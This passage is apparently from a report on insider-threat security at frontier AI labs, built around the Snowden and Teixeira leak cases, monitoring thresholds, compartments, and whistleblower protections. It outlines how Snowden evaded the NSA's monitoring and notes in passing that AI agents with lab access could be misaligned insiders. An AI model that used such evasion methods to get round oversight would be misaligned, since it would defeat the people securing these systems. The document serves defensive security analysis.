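The lab should therefore treat an alert as a reason to ask the employee what happened, and perhaps to offer help with a debt before a recruiter does. If it treated every alert as a sign of disloyalty, employees would have a strong reason to hide their problems.

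## Limiting and monitoring access, and the Snowden case

Background investigations, polygraph tests and record checks help an employer decide whom to trust. Some thieves will pass them, so agencies also limit how much each person can access and record what people do with that access. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), got past all of these protections. He copied a vast number of classified files in 2012 and 2013 and gave some of them to journalists.

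### Need-to-know and compartments

People with security clearances see only the secrets their jobs require, and a compartment applies this need-to-know rule to a whole subject. An official stores the compartment's material apart from everything else, keeps a list of the people who may see it, and adds a name only when someone's work requires it.

If all 300 people on the example lab's five secret projects can read everything, a single thief can take all five secrets, but if they can read only their own project's files, a thief can take only one. Vetting would have to catch four out of every five thieves to reduce the expected loss as much.

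The NSA had loosened this rule before Snowden arrived. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, intelligence agencies tried to share more information, because no single agency had known enough to piece the plot together. The NSA put reports, slides and court orders on an internal site where analysts could discuss them. Officials told NPR (2013) that anyone with a TS/SCI clearance could open the site.

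### Two-person rules and removable media

A two-person rule prevents an authorized person from completing a sensitive step alone. Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief information officer, described the agency's version in *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach* (Welna, 2014). An administrator has to badge in with a colleague, get the key to the equipment rack from someone else, and call another person before changing the operating software, so a thief would have to recruit or fool several people.

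Anderson said the NSA didn't have enough staff to watch each other continuously. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier warns that two-person control can double personnel costs. At $400,000 per person, giving each of the example lab's 200 weight custodians a full-time partner would cost another $80 million a year. If only a tenth of their work needed a second person, the cost would fall to $8 million, or $1.2 million with 30 custodians. This is a good reason to limit two-person control to a few dangerous steps, as the SL5 Standard does with operations on the weights.

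Copying files to a USB drive or disc is one of those steps. An employer can disable the ports on ordinary computers and allow copying only at a few stations, where a second person checks the files being copied. A lab would also have to control uploads to personal cloud accounts, since Ding used one to take Google's files.

### From a log to an alarm

Monitoring software turns a record of ordinary work into a warning in five steps:

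1. It logs what each user opens, searches for, copies and sends.
2. It uses several weeks of logs to set a baseline, meaning what is normal for that person and for others in the same job.
3. It flags activity far outside the baseline. For example, a researcher who usually opens 40 files a day might copy 4,000 in one night.
4. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project or a planned backup, and confirms it with a manager or the work records.
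5. If there isn't one, security staff restrict the account or question the employee.

The difficult choice is how unusual an event must be before the software flags it. Good public figures on false alarms are hard to find, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The table covers the example lab's 2,200 sensitive staff over 230 working days, or 506,000 person-days, and assumes that one employee steals files on five of those days.

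| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Innocent days flagged** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **False alarms a year** | 5,060 | 506 |
| **Review time at 30 minutes each** | 2,530 hours | 253 hours |
| **Chance of flagging any one day of theft** | 50% | 20% |
| **Chance of flagging the thief at least once** | 97% | 67% |

If *p* is the chance of flagging one day of theft, the last row is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. With the low threshold, the lab would almost certainly flag the thief, but analysts would see about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. After dismissing that many, they could easily dismiss the real one too.

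Limits on access make monitoring easier. If the lab blocked USB drives and personal cloud accounts on every sensitive computer, staff would rarely have an innocent reason to try them. Even if each person tried on one day in 10,000, the lab would get only about 51 alarms a year and could investigate each one properly.

The table is also based on the assumption that theft looks different from the thief's normal work, which isn't always true. Someone who copies a little every day from the start can make theft part of their own baseline, and some people move large numbers of files as part of their job, as Snowden did.

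### Snowden's jobs and clearances

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016). To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. They relied on documents and on officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. Many passages in the public version are blacked out.

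Snowden got his first Top Secret clearance through a University of Maryland language research center, which sponsored him in 2005. The investigation found one person who advised against giving him access. He passed a polygraph test and worked at the center's reception desk for four months. He then joined a CIA contractor, and in August 2006 the CIA hired him to maintain its communications systems.

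The CIA sent Snowden overseas in 2007. His supervisor there recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in about six months. In early 2009 he applied to a company that worked for the NSA. The NSA checked the clearance database that intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him, and approved his access. About three weeks later, his record contained new information, but the database did not alert the NSA.

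Dell soon bought the company, and Snowden worked for it as a systems administrator at an NSA site abroad. In 2010 Dell tried to move him to a job supporting the CIA. The CIA refused him access because of the entry in his record, so Dell put him in a job that didn't require a clearance. But the NSA took him back in 2012.

A reinvestigation in between should have resolved the difference. USIS, the contractor later accused of skipping quality reviews, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing negative. Its investigators had not tried to verify Snowden's CIA job or speak to his CIA supervisors, and they did not check his account of a past security violation he had admitted to. They found no character references beyond the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

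Snowden took another polygraph test before moving to the NSA's center in Hawaii in March 2012. The first attempt was inconclusive, but he passed the second. He began his mass downloads less than four months after the move. If he had not yet decided to take anything when he was tested, even a perfect lie detector would have cleared him.

### How he took the files

In Hawaii, Snowden was still a systems administrator for Dell. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers, including sensitive documents that belonged somewhere more secure. One official told NPR that Snowden "was observed" transferring the files, "but it was his job."

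On July 12, 2012, Snowden began downloading files in bulk with two common programs, wget and DownThemAll. The NSA allowed both on its network so that administrators could fetch large numbers of files over poor connections. Where an internal site numbered its pages in order, he wrote a short script to collect them all. He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he also asked several colleagues for their login credentials to reach files he couldn't open himself. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned.

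The volume of Snowden's copying did not trigger the NSA's alerts, because it resembled his assigned work. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden gave an explanation that fit his duties, and nobody checked it. The colleague had in effect compared him with others in the same job, which worked better than the automated alerts.

Snowden copied the files to removable media by exploiting a security gap in the type of desktop computer he had requested in August 2012. The exact steps remain secret. In March 2013 he joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst with access to more documents. His new desk didn't have the same type of computer, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours. He had no work reason to be there, and comparing his badge records with his new assignment could have raised an alarm.

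In May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor he needed two weeks of leave for medical treatment, then flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him missing to the NSA on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published the first story based on his documents.

The committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft: automatically detecting the downloading programs, denying removable media to staff who didn't need it, and requiring a second person for every transfer to such media. The last is the most convincing, because it doesn't rely on software to distinguish an administrator's theft from his work.

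Others disagreed about whether better monitoring would have caught him. The NSA had not finished installing insider-threat software when he began. Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's response to the leak, said in iTnews' *NSA installs new system controls in wake of Snowden leaks* that the software might have stopped him. William Binney, a former NSA technical director, told Welna that in the early 1990s the agency had rejected his plan to record every keystroke because employees found it too intrusive. He believed it would have exposed Snowden at once. Anderson said it would not have. More detailed logs might have caught the searches of colleagues' drives, which went beyond Snowden's job, but they would not have made his file transfers look unusual.

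### The dispute over how much he took

The committee wrote that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called that figure "nonsensical" in an interview with The Intercept (2016), saying it reflected what Snowden could have reached, not what he took.

Intelligence leaders' statements support much of Wizner's objection. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, later said nobody really knew what Snowden had taken. In remarks quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, he said the agency could accurately count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", which came to more than a million documents. In 2014 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, said Snowden had taken less than officials first thought, according to Newsweek.

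Far fewer documents reached journalists. Alexander put the number at 50,000 to 200,000, according to Reuters' *NSA chief says Snowden leaked up to 200,000 secret documents* (2013). By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500. The 1.5 million figure is best read as an estimate of what Snowden might have taken.

Because the Pentagon didn't know which documents a foreign government might have, it reviewed all 1.5 million. A lab that logged only which files people opened would have the same problem after a theft, so labs also need a reliable record of what left their networks.

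### The dispute over his motives

Snowden said he acted to expose illegal surveillance, and that his breaking point was Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013. The House Intelligence Committee replied that his mass downloads began eight months before that testimony. They started a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him for copying a senior official into an argument about a faulty software update. The committee also noted that he collected files indiscriminately and searched for documents about a job he had applied for.

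The timing undermines Snowden's story about the testimony, but it doesn't prove that he acted out of resentment. A co-worker from his earlier overseas post remembered him saying, well before the argument, that US surveillance had gone too far, but a co-worker in Hawaii recalled that he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

Barton Gellman, a journalist who received documents from Snowden, also disputed the committee's accuracy, responding to its published summary in an article for The Century Foundation. The committee had accused Snowden of lying about a high school equivalency diploma and about the injury that ended his Army training. Gellman said he had seen the diploma record and Army papers that diagnosed stress fractures in both legs, not the shin splints the committee described. Gellman was not neutral, since he was writing a book about Snowden and believed the leaks did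 more good than harm. But his corrections were specific, and the committee acknowledged the claim about the diploma in a footnote to its full report. His corrections weaken the committee's attack on Snowden's honesty more than its account of how he took the files.

The two sides also disagree about whether Snowden could have complained safely. He said he had raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence that he had. The committee argued that the law would have protected him, but conceded that the main whistleblower statute for intelligence staff did not explicitly prohibit retaliation.

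The committee's most serious allegation is that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow. Common Dreams (2016) objected that the committee offered no evidence and ignored his public criticism of the Russian government. Most of the relevant passage is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge the claim. Ledgett said in 2013 that investigators had found no sign that a foreign spy agency helped Snowden take the files. Both statements could be true, since the committee's allegation is about his contacts after the theft.

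A limit on removable media would have obstructed Snowden equally whether he acted from principle, resentment or loyalty to another country.

### What the NSA changed

The NSA responded with about 40 measures called "Secure the Net". It began tagging sensitive documents so that only approved people could open them and supervisors could see what those people did with them. It restricted removable media to areas under two-person control and locked its server rooms. According to Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Alexander said the two-person rule would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. He also planned to cut about 90 percent of the agency's roughly 1,000 systems administrator jobs by automating the work, The Fiscal Times reported.

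In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven that dealt with powerful accounts and reported in August 2016 that the work was less complete than the NSA had claimed.

| Measure | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| New system of tiered administrator access | Done |
| Count of systems administrators | Done |
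| Two-person control of data centers | Partly done; server racks unlocked at three sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not achieved |

The NSA failed to reduce the last two groups partly because it kept poor records. Before the leak, it did not know how many people had privileged access. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it later could not produce, and its list of people authorized to move data had become corrupted. The agency made users reapply for these permissions, treated the resulting total as a reduction, and then let the numbers grow.

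The inspector general chose these seven measures because they carried higher risks, so the results don't show how well the NSA did on the other 33. The agency accepted the recommendations but said it had acted urgently and that its layers of defense had significantly reduced the risk. Even so, in August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades.

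A lab that wanted to cut its custodians from 200 to 30 would first need an accurate list of the 200, generated from its systems rather than a spreadsheet. Otherwise it could report a large reduction without removing anyone's access.

### Access limits at AI labs

Frontier labs have begun to restrict access to parts of their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off some areas, and it keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate zones, according to Constantin, who cites the *Financial Times*. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

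Walls like these protect conversations and screens, which software can't. But they work only if people obey the rules or locked doors keep them out. Alfozan allegedly planted his recorder in a conference room he had no permission to enter.

The labs have published less about who can access what on their computers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one control that lets only approved programs run and another that limits how fast data can leave the network. OpenAI's safety framework promises extra security during development for any model that reaches its highest risk level, "Critical", or is expected to, even if OpenAI never releases it. But the essay found few details about what those measures would be.

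Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps protect model weights because the files are so large. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost 12 days to send it out, which gives analysts time to notice. But the thief could send a document describing a secret training method in under a second. Allowing only approved programs would not always stop theft either, since the NSA had approved the tools that Snowden used.

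Access rules also have to cover outside companies. In April 2026 a group of unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. AI agents also now hold much of the access inside labs, and vetting people does not cover them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in government insider-threat programs.

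### What compartments cost researchers

AI researchers build on each other's code and learn from each other's failed experiments. If two teams can't see each other's results, they may repeat the same expensive training run, or one may miss an error the other has already found.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows both sides of the trade-off. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how this nearly caused an accident at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Staff there didn't know enough about bomb physics to realize that storing purified uranium incorrectly could start a chain reaction. Feynman had to explain the danger to them before they could redesign the plant.

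Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, insisted on more openness. He held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the whole project, which helped them solve problems. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was spying for the Soviet Union, and he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Tighter compartments might have limited what he knew, but he would still have known a great deal because he worked on the design himself.

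Compartments didn't stop people from talking, either. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That number is weak evidence of how well the compartments worked, because nobody knows how many leaks there would have been without them.

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory suspended work after two classified computer disks appeared to be missing and staff raised safety concerns. The suspension lasted seven months in parts of the laboratory and affected almost all of its most important programs, according to GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory estimated the cost at $119 million, while the agency overseeing it put the figure at up to $367 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M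 Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). Investigators found that the disks had never existed and that someone had only recorded bar codes for them, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). These estimates reflect a shutdown and a bad inventory, so an AI lab can't use them to estimate the cost of everyday compartments.

If compartments took up 5 percent of working time, which is only a guess, the example lab would lose 100 person-years, or $40 million, a year by applying them to all 2,000 researchers and engineers. Applying them only to the 300 people on its five secret projects would reduce the loss to $6 million a year. Neither figure includes discoveries missed because two people didn't compare notes. The lab could reduce that loss by letting people talk freely within each project and appointing a few researchers to look across all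 five for duplicated work and shared errors. Those researchers would know more secrets than almost anyone else, so they would need the same deep vetting as the custodians.

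## Reporting and acting on warning signs, and the Teixeira case

Logs and observant colleagues help only if someone acts on what they reveal. A fellow administrator saw that Snowden's drive was unusually full, but nobody checked the explanation Snowden gave. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information online for more than a year. Members of his unit repeatedly noticed him seeking out intelligence he didn't need, but never told security officials everything they knew.

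### How the government organizes insider-threat programs

President Obama's Executive Order 13587, issued in October 2011, requires every agency that runs or uses classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat program. He issued it after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning had given hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Binding minimum standards followed in November 2012. The order and the standards are both in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

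Each agency head must put a senior official in charge. A central team then combines records that would otherwise stay in separate offices.

| Office | Records the team can use |
|---|---|
| **Security and counterintelligence** | Vetting files, polygraph reports, badge records, security violations, travel, foreign contacts and financial disclosures |
| **Computer security** | Usernames, access levels, activity logs, print logs and unauthorized use of removable media |
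| **Human resources** | Personnel and disciplinary files, payroll and requests to do outside work |

A team like this could have connected Hanssen's break-ins to colleagues' computers with his brother-in-law's report about unexplained cash.

Agencies must train cleared employees within 30 days of their starting work or getting access, and every year after that. The training covers how foreign services recruit people, which behavior to look for and how to report it. Agencies must also give staff a secure electronic way to report directly to the program.

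The standards don't say how much evidence justifies an inquiry. The team first reviews each lead and, if a threat seems possible, refers it to security, counterintelligence, the inspector general or the police. Each agency writes its own procedures but must document every case and resolve it promptly. Separate personnel-security rules generally let an agency suspend someone's access while it looks into a serious concern.

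An agency's threshold for calling the FBI is clearer, and it is low. Section 811 of a law passed after the Ames case requires an agency to tell the FBI immediately about any sign that someone may have disclosed classified information to a foreign power without authorization. A lab has no such duty when it loses trade secrets, but it can call the FBI voluntarily, as companies often do.

Agencies were slow to build these programs. Many had still not fully met the 2012 standards in 2018, when the government published advice for more advanced programs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) reports considerable progress in setting up programs since the order, but this does not measure how many leaks the programs prevent.

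### What investigators knew before they cleared Teixeira

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been talking about a video game. The local police refused him a firearms permit that year because of the remarks, according to a 2023 court filing by federal prosecutors.

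Teixeira joined the Air National Guard in September 2019. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), by the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force, is the main account of what followed. His background investigation turned up some negative information, but adjudicators weighed it against the rest of his record and approved him for TS/SCI access in June 2021. His unit learned only that he had passed, because the government doesn't routinely share the details.

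Clearing Teixeira was a harder decision than it looks in hindsight, because many teenagers say alarming things and a threat of violence at 16 is poor evidence that someone will leak documents at 20. But the Inspector General found signs that he could have received enhanced monitoring, and thought his unit might have reacted faster to later incidents if it had known about the concerns.

A central team could hold each employee's vetting file and consult it when a supervisor reports something new. This would be better than sending every file to the employee's supervisor, which would spread private information to people who might misuse it.

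### Four incidents in six months

Teixeira maintained classified workstations at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The job gave him an account on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries TS/SCI material. He needed the account to fix computers, but his work didn't require him to read the intelligence.

His unit blurred that distinction. It encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. Some of his colleagues believed that anyone with a clearance and an account could read whatever they found.

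| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on TS/SCI sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note | Told him to shred the note, ordered him to stop such research and wrote a memo |
| October 25, 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be TS/SCI information | Ordered him again to stop and wrote a second memo |
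| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence despite both orders | Wrote a third memo and told squadron leaders |

Nobody checked what the sticky note said or whether he had shredded it. After the January incident, the unit finally reported to security officials, but it greatly played down the problem and didn't hand over the memos, so the officials opened no inquiry.

By the first incident, Teixeira had been leaking for about half a year. The FBI dates his first posts on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, to February 2022, while prosecutors later put them in January. He began by typing out passages from classified documents. He reportedly worried about being caught copying text at work, so he took documents home, and around January 2023 he started posting photographs of them. The informal warnings may have led him to change his methods, although the reports don't establish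 that.

Teixeira had plenty of opportunity on night shifts. When no intelligence mission was running, a crew of three had the building to itself, and its members sometimes worked alone for hours. The unit had no controls on printing.

The three Discord groups where Teixeira allegedly posted had more than 150 members, according to *Alleged Air Force leaker shared intel with foreign nationals, FBI says* (Perez, 2023). Some members passed the material on. The FBI identified Teixeira about a week after news organizations reported the leak in early April 2023, and arrested him on April 13.

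The government had also recorded useful evidence before the leak became public. Teixeira ran hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his job, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. The FBI's affidavit cited logs showing that he had opened one of the leaked documents. As with Hanssen, investigators used such logs only after they had started looking for a culprit. If a central team had received the September memo, it could have checked his searches that week.

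### The punishments

The Inspector General concluded that three people in Teixeira's unit understood their duty to report him and deliberately withheld information. If any of them had come forward, the leak might have ended several months earlier. But investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting secrets online.

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and the commander of Teixeira's squadron both lost their posts. The Air Force also reassigned the intelligence group's work to other units.

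Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of unlawfully keeping and sharing defense information. Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison. In March 2025 he pleaded guilty at a court-martial to obstructing justice (Casey, 2025, *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice*). Under the plea deal he received a dishonorable discharge and no extra prison time.

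Prosecutors said Teixeira leaked to impress friends online. At his court-martial, he called the war in Ukraine "money-grabbing" and said his punishment was worth it if he had saved one life, according to CBS News. He was asking President Trump to reverse his convictions at the time, so his statement is weak evidence of why he started leaking. His supervisors could see that he had ignored two orders, whatever his motive.

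### Why colleagues stay silent

Teixeira's colleagues feared that security officials would "overreact". Such fear is common when staff believe that a report will either do nothing or end someone's career. They may then warn the colleague privately, which feels kinder but leaves no record for the next person who notices something.

The rules also confused people. Air Force guidance gave different instructions for different kinds of incidents, and some members thought telling a supervisor was enough. Inspectors held group sessions with 199 people from the wing, and 80 percent considered their security training ineffective. They took it on a single day packed with other mandatory courses, and many wanted practical exercises instead.

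There is little research on reporting. In a 2003 study for the Pentagon research center PERSEREC, based mainly on interviews and focus groups, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that employees were willing to report conduct obviously linked to security but reluctant to report a colleague's drinking, debts or family troubles. They recommended giving staff clearer, shorter guidance on what to report. That would help, but it would not have been enough at Otis, where the link to security was obvious and people still held back.

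In a large 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, respondents said they cared more about whether their agency would act on a report of wrongdoing than about how it would treat them for making one. Among those who had reported something and believed others knew it was them, about a third said they had faced retaliation or threats of it. The survey covered waste and lawbreaking by agencies, so its results may not fully apply to reports about a suspicious coworker. It also measured people's stated reasons, which can differ from what they do.

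Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2016 that employers should rely more on support and fair treatment to reduce insider threats. In their small survey, organizations whose staff felt better supported reported less insider misconduct. This is only a correlation, and misconduct could make an organization treat its staff with more suspicion. Still, a lab will probably receive more reports about debt if it usually responds to them by offering help.

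No study shows how much any of these measures increases the chance of catching a spy. The route a report takes is easier to analyze. If *r* is the chance that any one incident reaches the security team, and *n* is the number of incidents that colleagues notice, the chance that the team hears about at least one is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each of four incidents has a 30 percent chance of being passed on to the central team, the team has a 76 percent chance of hearing about at least one. At 50 percent each, that chance is 94 percent. But the formula assumes that a different person decides each time. If every report goes to one supervisor, and there is a 30 percent chance that this supervisor passes things on, the team's chance of hearing anything stays at 30 percent however many incidents there are. Otis was closer to this second case, because the same few people handled most of the reports. Letting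 staff report straight to the central team could therefore do more good than another hour of training.

### Thresholds for a lab

A lab that sets its thresholds in advance can make reporting less frightening, because staff know what will happen next. The example lab might use these:

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Check existing records** | One credible report or alert | An analyst |
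| **Question the employee** | Records don't explain the event, or a second warning arrives | The head of the program and a lawyer |
| **Suspend access, with pay** | A theft may be under way, or the employee has ignored a direct order about security | The head of security, with a review within ten working days |
| **Call the FBI** | Evidence of a crime or of a foreign government's involvement | The general counsel |

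Under these rules, the first incident would have led an analyst to check Teixeira's searches in the summer of 2022, and the second would have led to a formal interview. He would have lost his access by the end of October, before he began posting photographs. The rules would not have prevented his earlier posts, which he made before anyone noticed anything.

The checks would take little staff time. Suppose the lab's 5,000 employees make 100 reports a year and each report takes ten hours to review. Add 250 alerts from outside records at five hours each, and 506 alarms from monitoring software at half an hour each. The total is about 2,500 hours a year, or a little more than one full-time job. Serious inquiries take far longer, so the lab might want a team of four or five.

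### The teams that labs are building

Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI has hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia has hired 16. Most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. At those salaries, Anthropic's 33 hires would cost $6.6 million to $16.5 million a year.

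The numbers come from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, not from the companies. They count people hired, so they don't show how many have since left or how many investigate colleagues. Anthropic, for instance, was recently advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer, a job that usually involves studying outside attackers.

The clearest evidence that Anthropic watches its own employees is Constantin's account of its "internal risk" roles, for which it has recruited from US intelligence agencies. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, and former CIA deputy director David Cohen is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Nakasone and Cohen may bring useful contacts in government, but they are unlikely to review alerts or interview staff.

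Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people, something few corporate investigators know. But they learned their work in agencies that had broad legal powers and employees who had agreed to give up much of their privacy. Labs also can't assume that counterintelligence experience makes someone trustworthy, since Ames and Hanssen both used counterintelligence jobs to identify people they then betrayed. Internal-risk analysts can read sensitive files about everyone else, so someone outside the internal-risk team should audit what they look up.

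Companies should also watch for warning signs in executives. Jensen Huang stopped being Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board doesn't believe that she obtained company secrets, and China has denied any espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. A security team that reports only to the chief executive has no safe way to raise concerns about that person, so it should also be able to go to the board.

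### How security teams can end up investigating critics

An employee who is gathering evidence of a safety problem can look much like a thief. Both may open files outside their own project, save copies, contact people outside the company and be angry with their managers. A program that looks for these signs will find some critics along with any spies, even if nobody intends to punish dissent.

Executive Order 13587 forbids insider-threat programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a federal employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on other laws.

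A leak inquiry can end up collecting complaints about the agency running it, as happened at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2010 the FDA began monitoring the computers of several scientists who had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency said it was looking for the source of leaked confidential business information, and it may have had a genuine leak to investigate. But according to *The New York Times* in 2012, its software also captured the scientists' messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists.

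### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign governments, and had shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company's leaders were unhappy about this and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

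OpenAI later fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He said such sharing was normal at the company at the time, and that OpenAI had told him the earlier memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI denied this. A spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident and informed its board before he joined.

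The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in retaliation. By his own account, he sent an internal document outside the company, and an employer can reasonably object to that. But if OpenAI tolerated similar sharing by other employees, punishing him would look more like retaliation. An outside reviewer could have compared his case with others at the time, but there was none, so the public has only his statements and OpenAI's.

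His case also shows that dissent and security can be compatible, because he was asking for stricter protection against spies. If a lab punishes such warnings, its staff will raise fewer of them.

### Legal protection for AI staff

Two months after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. OpenAI had just been criticized for exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested equity if they disparaged the company, and it then released former employees from those terms.

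California has since filled part of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

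The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If 100 people at the example lab do that work, the other 4,900 have to rely on older laws. California already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor, but a careless decision about safety may be legal. It is also unclear whether the act would cover a memo like Aschenbrenner's, because weak protection of algorithmic secrets might not be a specific danger to public safety.

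A 2016 federal trade-secret law also protects people from liability if they confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover giving the secret to a journalist or posting it online.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting reports about security failures that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's memo fits that description well.

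### Keeping security inquiries apart from safety complaints

A lab doesn't have to wait for Congress to separate the two functions. It could adopt four rules:

- A different office, answering to the board, receives safety concerns. The insider-threat team can't see who has contacted it.
- The team must record a security reason, such as an unexplained file transfer, before it opens an inquiry. Criticism of the company never counts as one.
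- The team doesn't read messages to regulators, members of Congress or an employee's own lawyer. If it comes across one by accident, it hands the message to an outside lawyer.
- If the lab wants to punish someone who has raised a safety concern within the past year, an outside reviewer first checks how it treated others for similar conduct.

A spy could file a safety complaint to gain protection, so the fourth rule should delay punishment but not the suspension of access. At $400,000 a year per employee, ten working days of paid suspension costs the example lab about $15,400, a small price for stopping a possible theft. An innocent employee keeps their job and salary during the review.

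The rules would work less well for an employee who gives secrets to the press after the internal channel fails. Supporters of the open letter wanted companies to accept some public warnings when internal channels fail, as long as employees avoided releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. A lab could agree to tolerate public criticism that reveals no technical details, but it could hardly agree to tolerate the publication of a training method, because foreign developers could use the method whatever the employee's motives.

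## Researchers who are not US citizens

A lab can apply the same reporting and monitoring rules to all its staff regardless of citizenship, but the United States normally grants government clearances only to its own citizens. Non-citizens hold 880 of the example lab's 2,200 sensitive posts, so the lab has to decide what to do about staff who normally can't get a clearance, the strictest form of vetting.

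### Birthplace, education and citizenship

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Khawam and Schnabel take this estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The share who are foreign citizens must be lower, because many people who came from abroad have since become US citizens, but readers often confuse the two figures.

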